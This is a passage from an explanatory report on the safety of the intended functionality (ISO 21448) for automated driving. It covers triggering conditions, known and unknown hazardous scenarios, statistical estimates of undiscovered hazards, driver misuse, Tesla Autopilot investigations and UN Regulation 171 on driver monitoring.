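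The wrong predictions probably mattered more than the suppressed braking. The system could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and could increase its deceleration no faster than 5 m/s³. By a rough calculation, the SUV needed about 42 metres to stop within these limits. It was about 48 metres from the pedestrian when the system first classified her as a bicycle, so a correct prediction then could have prevented the crash. By the time the system detected the emergency, immediate braking within the same limits would have reduced the speed by only about 9 mph.

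The operator was the last safeguard against a collision, but she was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor. Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and AEB without fully replacing them.

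### Conditions that people can name

A person pushing a bicycle across a road is easy to describe and write a test for, but many of the conditions that cause a neural network's errors are harder to describe. Nolte and colleagues explain that these networks are highly nonlinear, which lets them learn complicated relationships but also means a slight change in the input can change the output significantly. A network might classify a sign correctly in one camera image and report a car in the next, although a person would see no relevant difference between the images.

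Engineers usually look for triggering conditions among familiar categories such as rain, glare and distance, which may match a network's failures only loosely. Suppose a detector makes an error in 2% of images taken in rain and 0.5% of those taken in dry weather, and it rains 10% of the time. Rain makes an error four times as likely, so calling it a triggering condition is reasonable. Yet about 70% of errors occur in dry weather, and restricting the function to dry roads would not prevent any of them.

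In 2019, ISO also defined an "erroneous pattern" as an input that can trigger unintended behaviour. This definition is closer to how a network fails, but less useful for planning. Engineers can estimate how often it rains and exclude heavy rain from the ODD, but they cannot do either for a pattern of pixels that nobody can describe. They can measure the network's overall failure rate, but the next failure may look nothing like the previous ones.

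Even familiar conditions need testing. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, treat far distance and rain as "potential" triggering conditions and use statistical tests to examine a lidar detector under each.

### Automated searches

Engineers can use simulation to test many potential triggering conditions. In the method described in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023), they run a test with a potential condition and compare the result with the function's normal performance. If the condition affects the output, they count it as an actual triggering condition and look for the threshold at which the effect begins. For automatic emergency braking, they might increase the simulated rain until the detector misses a pedestrian. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case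 for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) defines a use case for identifying triggering conditions of a collision avoidance function on a hardware-in-the-loop platform, which connects real hardware to a simulation. Both approaches need somebody to suggest the conditions, and the tool suite paper concludes that there are too many to cover manually.

Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, propose a way to find triggering conditions that are not yet on the list. They combine a Bayesian network, which represents how the probabilities of different factors and errors depend on one another, with a statistical hypothesis test. Experts examine selected scenes, presumably those that the known conditions do not explain well, and suggest what might have caused the problem.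 The engineers add these suggestions to the network and test it again. The statistics narrow the search, but a person still has to recognise and name the condition.

In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (October 2026) gave much of this work to two language models running on a laptop. One model writes scenarios based on descriptions of the system, its environment and its safety requirements. The other criticises them, and the first revises them before a simulator runs them. If the system under test performs badly, for example by completing no more than 45 of 50 runs, the program prompts for similar scenarios. Otherwise it prompts for scenarios that differ from the recent ones.

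Hodge and colleagues tested the framework on a simulated robot, not a road vehicle. The robot had learned by trial and error to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order while avoiding obstacles. The researchers compared 512 scenarios from the language models with two sets of 512 random scenarios and ran each scenario 50 times. The robot completed about 80% of the runs in the random scenarios. It completed a smaller share and collided with obstacles more often in the scenarios from the language models.

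Hodge and colleagues grouped the scenarios by their written descriptions and identified two triggering conditions. One was a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point, and one such scenario led to 144 collisions in 50 runs. The other was a blocked tile that forced the robot to reverse, although it had no rear-facing lidar. The second finding is especially useful because it links a triggering condition to a specific insufficiency that engineers can fix.

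The comparison with random scenarios is less convincing. The language models usually chose the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes exceeded the limit on obstacles, while the random scenarios varied in both. Some of the additional failures may therefore come from a more crowded room. A comparison with random scenarios that have the same numbers of obstacles and tiles would show how much the placement contributed. Hodge and colleagues also found that the language models covered less of the scenario space, and recommend using both methods.

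The descriptions came from a language model and may not capture why the robot failed. The scenario with the lowest score belongs to the "dense cluster" group, but according to its description, the model had also reduced the obstacles near the start. The robot senses its surroundings with only seven lidar beams, and all the obstacles are stationary, so engineers can inspect a layout and check the explanation. Checking an explanation would be much harder for a camera-based detector whose errors depend on small differences between images.

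## Known and unknown hazardous scenarios

ISO 21448 separates the hazardous scenarios that developers know about from those they do not, and calls for different evidence about each. For example, the blocked tile that forced Hodge and colleagues' simulated robot to reverse was dangerous before anyone found it. Finding it did not make the robot safer, but gave engineers something specific to test and fix.

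### The four areas

ISO sorts scenarios by whether the developers know them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. With the AEB and the road sign as the example, the four areas look like this:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2: a sign that makes the AEB brake in a test | Area 1: a sign that the AEB ignores in a test |
| Unknown | Area 3: a sign nobody has considered that would make the AEB brake | Area 4: a sign nobody has considered that the AEB would ignore |

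In 2019, ISO called scenarios "safe" or "unsafe" without defining either word in its list of terms. Since 2022, it has used "hazardous". A scenario is hazardous in this sense if it causes hazardous behaviour, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*. False braking on an empty road therefore seems to count as hazardous, although many people would call it safe because no vehicle is following.

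Whether a scenario is hazardous also depends on the vehicle. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes a driving function whose radar has too narrow a field of view for curved roads. A slower car ahead on a curve is a triggering condition that makes the scenario hazardous for this function. Without such a condition, the function works as intended and the scenario is not hazardous. A car whose radar has a wider field of view could handle both scenarios.

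*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* found no objective definition that separates known from unknown scenarios, and concluded that the distinction depends on the stakeholder's perspective. For instance, a camera supplier may know about a problem that the car maker does not.

### How scenarios move between areas

When engineers discover a hazardous scenario by analysis, in simulation or on the road, it moves from Area 3 to Area 2. Adee and colleagues look for an excess of scenes that a model of the known conditions fails to explain. A correct model tested at a 5% significance level should fail on about 5% of scenes by chance. They attribute a higher failure rate to a triggering condition that is missing from the model.

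Engineers can then move the scenario from Area 2 to Area 1 by improving the function or restricting it. They might retrain the detector to recognise the sign, or limit the AEB so that a misread sign no longer causes hard braking. In the second case the detector still makes the mistake, but the vehicle no longer behaves hazardously.

Scenarios can also move back. A retrained detector may start to misidentify a sign it used to ignore, and until somebody repeats the test, the developers will wrongly believe the scenario is in Area 1. In 2019, ISO recommended that developers retest every release against the triggering events that had produced potentially hazardous behaviour, but allowed them to reduce the scope of testing if they justified it.

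### Why the size of an area does not measure risk

In 2019, ISO described Areas 1 to 3 as a "mental model" and suggested imagining the size of each area as the proportion of scenarios in it. Developers had to argue that Areas 2 and 3 were "sufficiently small" and that the residual risk was therefore acceptable. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios* explains that in the 2022 text, the size of an area represents the number of scenarios and not their risk, which also depends on how often they occur and how severe the harm is.

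Nobody measures these areas, and a count would depend on how finely engineers divide traffic into scenarios. Even an exact count could mislead. Suppose engineers know 41 scenarios in which an AEB system brakes unnecessarily. Forty involve unusual signs on highways, and one involves a common type of underpass in slow city traffic.

| Per million hours of driving | 40 highway signs together | Underpass |
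|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 40 | 10,000 |
| Chance of false braking per encounter | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 |
| False braking | 20 | 100 |
| Chance of serious injury per false braking | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Serious injuries | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Fixing the underpass would remove five-sixths of the false braking, although it is only one of the 41 scenarios. The other 40 involve the signs and account for the remaining sixth. The engineers should probably fix the signs first, because the car brakes for them at highway speed, which causes ten times as many serious injuries as the underpass does.

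The calculation follows the method that *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) proposed for the 2022 standard. The method multiplies the probabilities along each chain from triggering condition to harm and adds up the results for all identified chains. The sum can exceed the actual probability of harm because two triggering conditions can coincide and be counted twice, but it is an upper limit only if all harm comes from identified chains. The 0.22 serious injuries in the example include none from Area 3.

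### Tests for known scenarios

For the Clause 10 tests of sensors, decision algorithms, actuators and the integrated system, ISO listed three common methods in 2019: tests against requirements, tests of the vehicle in selected scenarios, and in-the-loop tests, in which the real software or hardware runs in a simulated environment. It also listed methods specific to each stage:

- **Sensors:** engineers measure properties such as range and precision, vary the weather and light, examine ageing, and check the sensor as mounted on the vehicle.
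- **Decision algorithms:** engineers add noise to the inputs and check whether supposedly independent parts of the system really are independent.
- **Actuators:** engineers test the brakes or steering in cold and damp conditions, under different loads and after ageing.
- **Integrated system:** engineers feed in randomised inputs, such as flipped camera images or radar ghost targets, and test whether people can control the vehicle's reactions.

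For sensors and decision algorithms, engineers can also inject inputs that trigger the hazardous behaviour. In 2019, ISO counted object classification among the decision algorithms, but the 2022 headings follow the sense-plan-act model, which would place the AEB's detector under sensing.

The 2022 clause ends with a new part on residual risk. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios*, the risk from known hazardous scenarios is not unreasonable if their probability meets the validation targets. A scenario can therefore stay in Area 2 if it is rare enough, so developers need to know how often each scenario occurs in traffic as well as how the car responds to it.

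### Tests for unknown scenarios

Engineers cannot write a test for a scenario they have not thought of, so under Clause 11 they have to sample scenarios. They must show with sufficient confidence that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria. This is stricter than the 2019 version, where the goal for Area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios, was to minimise that area as far as possible "with an acceptable level of effort".

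ISO's 2019 list for this clause has twelve methods, including long-term vehicle tests, fleet tests, randomised inputs, simulation, tests of corner cases (rare or unusual conditions), worst-case analysis and comparison with existing systems. The 2022 methods include varying scenario parameters systematically or at random. Betschinske and colleagues also mention real-world exploration and long-term fleet tests.

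An engineer who simulates a selected corner case may discover a hazard, but the result doesn't show how often customers will meet other hazards. Only a sample that represents real traffic can show that, and most of that sample will be uneventful driving. In 2019, ISO asked developers to justify the length of each test and to show that the inputs represented the environment or the specific scenario. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce field testing and found none that could fully replace it.

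### Estimating what remains undiscovered

Engineers can plot the number of distinct hazardous scenarios they have found against the number of scenarios they have recorded. This discovery curve usually rises quickly at first and then flattens as the same problems recur. Its slope approximates the probability that the next scenario will reveal a new problem. Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the total probability of everything not yet observed, and *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) illustrates it with balls of unknown colours drawn from an urn. A flat curve is reassuring only if the sample is representative, because a fleet that keeps driving the same roads will also stop finding new problems.

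The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a simple estimate of the missing mass while working on the Enigma cipher. The estimate is the number of types that have occurred exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If one observation is removed at random, its type is missing from the rest only if that type occurred exactly once. The share of such observations therefore indicates how often a new observation will be of a new type.

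Suppose a test fleet records 100,000 scenarios, and its AEB brakes falsely in 200 of them. Engineers sort these cases into 60 types, 30 of which occurred only once. An estimated 30/200, or 15%, of future false braking will then come from types the engineers have not seen. If they fixed all 60 known types without changing anything else, they should still expect about 30 cases of false braking per 100,000 scenarios.

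*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) describes a version restricted to "interesting" items, which here are the hazardous types. This version divides by all observations, hazardous or not, which gives 30/100,000, or a 0.03% chance that the next scenario contains a new type of false braking.

Ecologists use a related formula, Chao's lower bound, to estimate the number of unseen species, and *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) mentions it as background to its own method. The bound is the square of the number of types seen once, divided by twice the number of types seen twice. In the example, this gives 900/24, or at least 38 undiscovered types. The engineers may therefore have missed more than a third of all types, although the missed types cause only about 15% of the false braking.

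Neither number measures how dangerous the undiscovered types are. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that results on the missing mass apply only to the total probability of all unseen events, not to each one. The 15% could consist mostly of one moderately common nuisance or of many rare scenarios that cause fatal crashes.

The estimate can also be too imprecise for rare hazards. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its expected squared error is about 0.61/n in the worst case, where n is the number of observations. With 100,000 observations, that is a root-mean-square error of about 0.25 percentage points, eight times the 0.03% in the example. The real error is probably much smaller here because false braking makes up only 0.2% of the data. Still, engineers would need about 600 billion observations for this formula to guarantee an error of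 one in a million.

### The coupon-collector argument

Engineers can also estimate how much data they need before they have probably seen every category of scenario, which is known as the coupon collector's problem. If a category makes up a share p of all scenarios, the chance of missing it in n independently drawn scenarios is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so engineers need about 30,000 scenarios to have a 95% chance of seeing a category that occurs once in 10,000.

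Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied this argument to drone recordings of German highways. They trained a neural network on 9,841 three-second scenarios to sort them into categories, using three levels of detail. They then added a hypothetical unseen category and simulated random draws until every category, including the new one, had appeared. These are the numbers of scenarios they needed for 95% confidence:

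| Number of known categories | New category: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

In the last column, the new category is by far the rarest, so it largely determines the result, which is close to 3/p. The number of known categories matters much more in the first column, presumably because some of the finer categories contain only one or two recorded scenarios and are rarer than the new one. Engineers could reduce the required data by using fewer categories, but Roßberg and colleagues warn that this could group dissimilar scenarios together. They found no reliable way to choose the best number. They also ran far fewer simulations than their formula required, so the figures are approximate.

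The results are a weaker guide to real traffic than the table may suggest. Roßberg and colleagues balanced their data so that staying in lane, changing to the left and changing to the right were about equally common, so the frequency of each category differs from that in real traffic. They also described each scenario only by the positions and speeds of vehicles. Two scenes with the same traffic, one in sunshine and one in fog, would therefore be in the same category, and a confusing road sign would not appear in the data, however much was collected.

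*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) separates the question of whether driving data contain everything relevant in the operational design domain from the question of whether the scenarios describe everything relevant in the data. The coupon-collector argument addresses the first question, but only for the categories engineers have chosen to describe.

Practitioners seem to decide when to stop collecting scenarios largely by judgement. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that practitioners keep adding scenarios from road data and generation tools. The participants did not report an established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient.

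### The heavy-tail objection

Finding and fixing hazards works well if a moderate number of hazards cause most of the risk. It may fail if the distribution of hazards has a heavy tail, meaning that very many hazards are each extremely rare but together cause much of the risk.

Two hypothetical cars both brake falsely once every 100 hours. The first has 100 types of false braking, each of which occurs once every 10,000 hours. The second has a million types, each of which occurs once every 100 million hours. In 100,000 hours of testing, each car brakes falsely about 1,000 times. Engineers see each of the first car's types about ten times and can fix practically all of them. In the second car, nearly every case is a new type, so fixing all the types seen in testing removes only about 0.1% of the false braking.

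In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) apply this objection to SOTIF. They argue that if triggering events have a heavy tail, developers may be unable to afford to find enough unknown hazardous scenarios for high confidence, even when all the available evidence suggests that the car is safe. They imagine a developer with 100 million miles of recorded road data. An event that happens on average once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from this data. If ten different events this rare are absent, together they will occur about once every 10 million miles. Simulations based on the data will probably omit them too.

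Koopman and Wagner presented the heavy tail as a possibility. In a more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman expects self-driving cars to face one and argues that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars learning that they cannot catch every case. He mostly gives examples rather than a measured distribution, so how heavy the tail is remains uncertain. Good-Turing estimation could help engineers find out. For the second hypothetical car, almost every type of false braking would have occurred exactly once, so the engineers would correctly estimate that nearly all future false braking will be of new types. The method only works when the hazards are common enough in total to appear in the tests.

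Developers arguably do not have to find every hazard. Clause 11 requires a sufficiently low residual risk, and a long enough representative test can measure the total rate of hazardous behaviour without anyone identifying the causes. Koopman agrees that the question is whether developers can catch enough cases to accept the remaining risk. However, demonstrating a very low rate requires a large amount of driving.

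Rare hazards may also share a cause. If the second car misreads a million different signs because its detector ignores their height above the road, a single change might fix most of these errors. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) accepts that generalising from observed data to classes of unusual situations will help, but doubts that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing will be enough.

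Simulation can make rare events easier to study. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues developed a method for estimating the probability of dangerous events in simulation. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* illustrates the need for such methods with the example of one car following another. Most combinations of speed and distance are harmless, so most random tests reveal little. Engineers can instead simulate the dangerous combinations more often and correct for this in the calculation. If they make a situation 1,000 times as common as in traffic, they count each resulting collision as one-thousandth of a collision. This works well for speeds and distances, but it cannot estimate the risk from an object missing from the simulator.

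Other proposals address the hazards that will remain unknown at release. A vehicle could detect an unfamiliar situation and slow down or ask a remote assistant for help. Koopman considers such assistants necessary for most robotaxis today, but notes that machine-learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations and may not ask for help. An assistant may also need tens of seconds to understand the scene, which is far too long for emergency braking. Koopman and Wagner propose releasing a vehicle when developers have good reason to expect it to be safe, then using reports from the road to reduce the remaining uncertainty.

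### What "known" means for a learned detector

A learned detector may handle one instance of a scenario correctly and fail on another that looks almost the same, so the same named scenario can have instances in both Area 1 (known and not hazardous) and Area 2 (known and hazardous).

A small difference in a scene can change what the car should do. Koopman compares a person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a movable pole. The car should stop at the fixed sign and continue when the way is clear, but it must wait for the worker to turn the other sign to "slow". The training data probably includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but the correct response depends on how they are combined.

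In other cases the correct response is the same and only the detector's output changes. Koopman's team once tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Koopman therefore defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. By this definition, a scenario can be an edge case even if the developers know about it, as these developers surely knew that pedestrians wear raincoats.

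Retraining on the failed case may not solve the problem. Koopman cites a March 2026 report in *Wired* about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. Even when a retrained detector passes the original test, engineers need to test other instances of the scenario before moving it to Area 1.

The number of test instances engineers need depends on the failure rate they can accept. If a detector recognises pedestrians in yellow raincoats in all of 20 randomly chosen instances, its failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the engineers would need 299 instances without a failure. The instances also have to represent the variety on the road, because 299 consecutive frames from one video would repeat nearly the same test.

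*Blind-Spot Mass* addresses part of this problem by extending Good-Turing estimation from cases that have never occurred to cases with too few observations. In the earlier AEB example, 12 types of false braking occurred exactly twice, so the estimated total probability of the types seen once is 2 × 12/200, or 12%. Together with the 15% from unseen types, this means about 27% of future false braking would come from types that the engineers have observed at most once. The 30 types seen once are already on their list of known scenarios.

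## Foreseeable misuse and driver interaction

A driver can cause a hazardous scenario, for example by switching on a highway function in a town or by falling asleep in a car that needs supervision. In 2022, ISO defined misuse as using a system in a way that its manufacturer or service provider did not intend. Misuse need not be deliberate, and ISO notes that it can result from overconfidence in the system. Developers identify foreseeable misuse under Clause 7 and address it under Clause 8.

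### Where misuse ends and abuse begins

The standard excludes feature abuse, and its definition of misuse leaves out deliberate alterations to the system and use intended to cause harm.

ISO widened its definition of feature abuse while it was writing the standard. In 2019, the term covered only intentional alterations to the way the system operates. A later draft extended it to any intentional action that clearly violates the intended use, and gave the example of a substitute hand that fools a sensor into detecting the driver's hands on the wheel. The scope of the 2022 standard keeps the wider definition but omits the example.

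By the same reasoning, hanging a weight on the steering wheel is abuse, because the driver does it on purpose and only to defeat a safety measure. A driver who falls asleep is misusing the system, whether or not the car detects it. ISO also counts it as misuse when a driver activates an automated system outside the ODD given in the user manual, such as a highway function in a town. The word "clearly" is probably why this is not abuse, even though the driver acts on purpose and against the manual, since many drivers have not read the manual and some do not realise that a particular road is outside the ODD.

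Leaving the driver's seat is harder to classify. In 2019, ISO listed "driver vacated seat" as intentional misuse in a sample analysis, but a developer could now argue that it clearly violates the intended use. The standard would then not require the developer to analyse it, although drivers would be just as likely to do it. A driver putting a weight on the steering wheel is about as easy to predict as a driver napping, so intent is a poor guide to what a developer can foresee.

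### Three routes to harm

In its 2019 model of a hazardous event, ISO marked three points at which misuse can contribute.

Misuse can put the vehicle in a scenario that it cannot handle. If a driver uses a highway function in a town, it may not detect a red traffic light, perhaps because its developers never trained the detector on traffic lights. In the 2022 terminology, using the function there is direct misuse, which ISO treats as a potential triggering condition. The misuse may be only part of the triggering condition, since the car does nothing dangerous until it reaches the light.

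Misuse can also create the hazard directly, and ISO's example is mode confusion. A driver who wrongly thinks that lane keeping is active may let go of the wheel, and the car drifts out of its lane. Because the function was off and made no error, this fits the definition of direct misuse only if the drifting itself counts as the hazardous behaviour. ISO's table of hazard causes also lists inadequate design of the driver-vehicle interface, with user confusion as an example. If the symbols for "active" and "standby" look alike, the designers have contributed to the confusion.

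Misuse can also remove the human control that the design relies on. ISO calls this indirect misuse. If a driver falls asleep while using a Level 2 system, a steering error becomes harder to control, but ISO does not consider the sleep a triggering condition because it does not cause the error. Indirect misuse can also make an accident more severe, as when a passenger unbuckles a seat belt in a moving car.

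Engineers can test for direct misuse much as they test for other triggering conditions, for example by running a highway function in a mock town on a test track or in simulation. Indirect misuse affects the controllability of every hazard that depends on a supervising driver, including hazards that misuse does not cause.

ISO gives the example of a Level 2 highway assistant with a sensing insufficiency that can send the car along a wrong path, and a driver-monitoring camera that sometimes fails to detect inattention. Harm requires a triggering condition for the sensing error, an inattentive driver, and another triggering condition that makes the monitoring fail. Suppose the car takes a wrong path once every 1,000 hours, the driver is inattentive in one of ten such cases, and the monitoring fails in one of 20 of those. The car would then follow a wrong path uncorrected once every 200,000 hours.

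As with the chain for false braking, the probabilities may depend on one another. A low sun could dazzle the road camera and also spoil the monitoring camera's image of the driver's eyes. If the two failures tend to coincide, one in 20 is too optimistic.

### The guide-word method

An annex to ISO's 2019 specification describes a systematic method for finding misuse scenarios. It resembles a HAZOP, but the guide words describe human errors instead of deviations in a technical output. ISO based the human factors part on the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which was developed to analyze aviation accidents.

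Engineers start with a performance limitation and ask who might misuse the system. They then go through six guide words in three groups, which follow the steps by which a person responds to a situation:

- **Recognition:** the driver does not understand something, or recognises it wrongly because there is too much information.
- **Judgement:** the driver misjudges the situation because of a wrong impression.
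- **Action:** the driver makes a slip, breaks a rule intentionally, or is unable to act.

For each guide word, the engineers consider how the driver operates the system, how the vehicle behaves and what warnings it gives. This makes 18 combinations for each limitation and each person. They also consider the environment, such as the weather and the type of road.

In ISO's own example, a car on a highway loses track of the lane boundary and warns the driver, who does not take over because they do not know what the warning means. A row for a different limitation might look like this:

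| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Performance limitation | A Level 2 highway assistant does not detect a lorry standing across the lane |
| Stakeholder | Driver |
| Process and guide word | Judgement: misjudgement |
| Interaction | Vehicle behaviour |
| Environment | Night, straight road, no other traffic ahead |
| Misuse scenario | The car has braked for slower traffic for weeks. The driver assumes it will brake for anything, reads a message and does not see the lorry |

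The guide word helps developers identify a suitable measure. A clearer warning might help the driver in ISO's example, but not here, because the car has not detected the lorry and so gives no warning. The developers would have to improve the detector or keep the driver's attention on the road.

The categories are imprecise. ISO gives dozing off as an example of a slip in one table and puts a sleeping driver under "unable" in the next. This hardly matters as long as somebody writes the scenario down. More importantly, the method produces no probabilities. An engineer can fill in the row about the lorry without knowing whether one driver in ten or one in a thousand reads messages at the wheel, and that proportion largely determines the risk. ISO presents the method only as a starting point.

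### Supervision on US roads

Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, is probably the best-documented case of indirect misuse. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all of those it had sold in the United States. The stated defect was that Autopilot's controls might not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse. Tesla's remedy was a software update that added alerts and checks on the driver's engagement. In SOTIF terms, the recall addressed an inability to prevent or detect indirect misuse, but not the perception errors that the driver was supposed to catch.

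NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024. It had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. Of 467 crashes it sorted by type, 211 were frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. When it closed the case, NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because crashes had continued and drivers could easily reverse some of the changes.

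Inattentive drivers crashed while using Autopilot, but these counts do not show that Autopilot made crashes more frequent, because drivers without it also look at their phones and NHTSA had no comparable data on distance driven.

In a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018, Autopilot steered a Tesla out of its lane and towards a damaged barrier. The driver, who was probably distracted by a game on his phone, did not react. Autopilot measured the driver's engagement by the force of his hands on the steering wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board considered this ineffective, since a driver can hold the wheel without watching the road.

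Other manufacturers' safeguards also did badly. In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems and found eleven poor, two marginal and one acceptable. The ratings cover features such as attention monitoring and escalating warnings, and are not based on crash rates.

In another IIHS study, published later that year, 14 volunteers drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot and received 3,858 attention warnings, or roughly one every three miles. Fewer warnings escalated as the weeks passed. The researchers suspected that the drivers had learned the timing of the warnings and fitted other activities around them. The study shows that this can happen, but with 14 volunteers and one make of car, it gives only a rough idea of how common it is.

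It is also doubtful whether partial automation prevents crashes overall. Vezess' *Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (2026), a Hungarian news report, cites IIHS data in which automatic emergency braking was effective, but adaptive cruise control combined with lane keeping brought no significant improvement. This may be because emergency braking backs up a driver who is still driving, whereas partial automation also changes what the driver does.

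### Errors in driver monitoring

A car can monitor its driver with steering wheel sensors, a camera, or both. The wheel sensors detect touch or turning force. A camera system uses the driver's eyes or head position to estimate where the driver is looking. Many camera systems use machine learning, so they can have performance insufficiencies of their own, with triggering conditions such as sunglasses or strong light from one side.

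Monitoring can miss an inattentive driver or warn an attentive one. In the IIHS study, about half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, apparently because the hand applied too little force. The system was wrong about the hands in these cases, but some of the warnings may still have been warranted because the driver was looking away.

The share of warnings that are false depends on how often drivers are inattentive and on how accurate the monitoring is. Suppose a driver is inattentive during 50 of 1,000 stretches of road. A camera system that detects 90% of the inattentive stretches will give 45 correct warnings and miss five. If it also gives a warning in 5% of the attentive stretches, it will give about 48 false warnings, so about half of all warnings will be false. Drivers may learn to ignore the warnings. The developers could make the system less sensitive,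 but it would then miss more inattentive drivers.

Even when these systems measure a driver's hands and eyes correctly, they can fail to detect inattention. A driver can look straight ahead while thinking about something else, and may then react too late.

### UN Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. In countries that apply the regulation, authorities check vehicle types against it before approving them for sale. The United States does not use this approval system.

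The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires manufacturers to take effective measures against reasonably foreseeable misuse and unauthorised modification of the system. Its introduction says that the systems it covers should aim to prevent foreseeable risks from "misuse or abuse". A manufacturer would therefore have difficulty arguing that a weight placed on the steering wheel is solely the driver's responsibility.

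The original version took effect in September 2024. It requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes, with head position as a supplement. Looking at the dashboard or instrument panel counts as looking away. A weight on the steering wheel would not satisfy the eye check. The system may activate only if the driver is seated with the belt fastened and the monitoring works.

UNECE sets these time limits for warnings at speeds above 10 km/h, counted from the moment the driver lets go of the wheel or looks away:

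| Latest time for | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 15 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Instruction to take control | no separate limit | 13 seconds |
| Start of an automatic safe stop | 25 seconds | 18 seconds |

The first request to put hands on the wheel may come up to five seconds later if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road. This delay also shifts the later limits. Manufacturers can choose shorter times or skip stages.

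At 130 km/h, a car covers about 180 metres in the five seconds before the first request and about 650 metres in 18 seconds. In the Tempe crash, the driving system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. If a driver looked away at that moment, a system that just met these limits could give its first request 0.6 seconds before the collision. Monitoring that works as specified can therefore act too late to prevent a crash. It is better suited to long inattention, such as sleep, than to a brief glance away at the wrong moment.

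Drivers can also avoid a warning by looking back at the road briefly. Under UNECE rules, they count as attentive again only after looking at a relevant area for at least 200 milliseconds, and manufacturers need a strategy for repeated short glances away. After prolonged inattention, the system must stay unavailable until the driver next starts the car. This lockout must apply, at the latest, once the car has had to begin its response to an unavailable driver more than once.

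The paragraphs on driver monitoring set time limits but no maximum rate of missed or false detections. Manufacturers must document their monitoring and demonstrate it to the authority, so what accuracy is sufficient depends partly on the assessor. UNECE also acknowledges that the systems cannot currently assess cognitive disengagement directly.

Other requirements address direct misuse and mode confusion. If the system detects that it has left the conditions it was designed for, it must notify the driver and go into standby. The manufacturer must declare any limits of those conditions that the system cannot detect, and justify why this is safe. This would be hard to justify for a highway function that cannot tell a highway from a town street. The display must clearly distinguish the system's status from that of any automated driving system in the car. When the driver switches the assistance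 off, no other system may automatically take over continuous steering or speed control.

Regulators are now extending what these systems may do. The original text left the paragraphs on hands-off driving for later. The 02 series of amendments covers system-initiated manoeuvres on roads other than highways, and manoeuvres while the car is not prompting the driver to hold the wheel. It also includes stricter monitoring and mandatory reporting of safety-critical events, according to *UN R171* (2026), an entry on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs.

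The countries concerned adopted the package in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). It is probably not in force yet, since a United Nations notice (2025) about earlier amendments refers to a six-month period after notification. GlobalAutoRegs also reports a separate proposal from April 2026 that would let cars built to the previous series withhold hands-on requests on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h.

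At a meeting in January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before extending them, and Norway's raised a similar question. The head of the drafting group answered that each series adds new uses and does not correct safety deficiencies. The chair said that safety data from all delegations would be welcome. Neither the head of the drafting group nor the chair cites an evaluation in the minutes that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces. Norway welcomed the stricter monitoring but was concerned that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

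### Whether inattention should count as misuse

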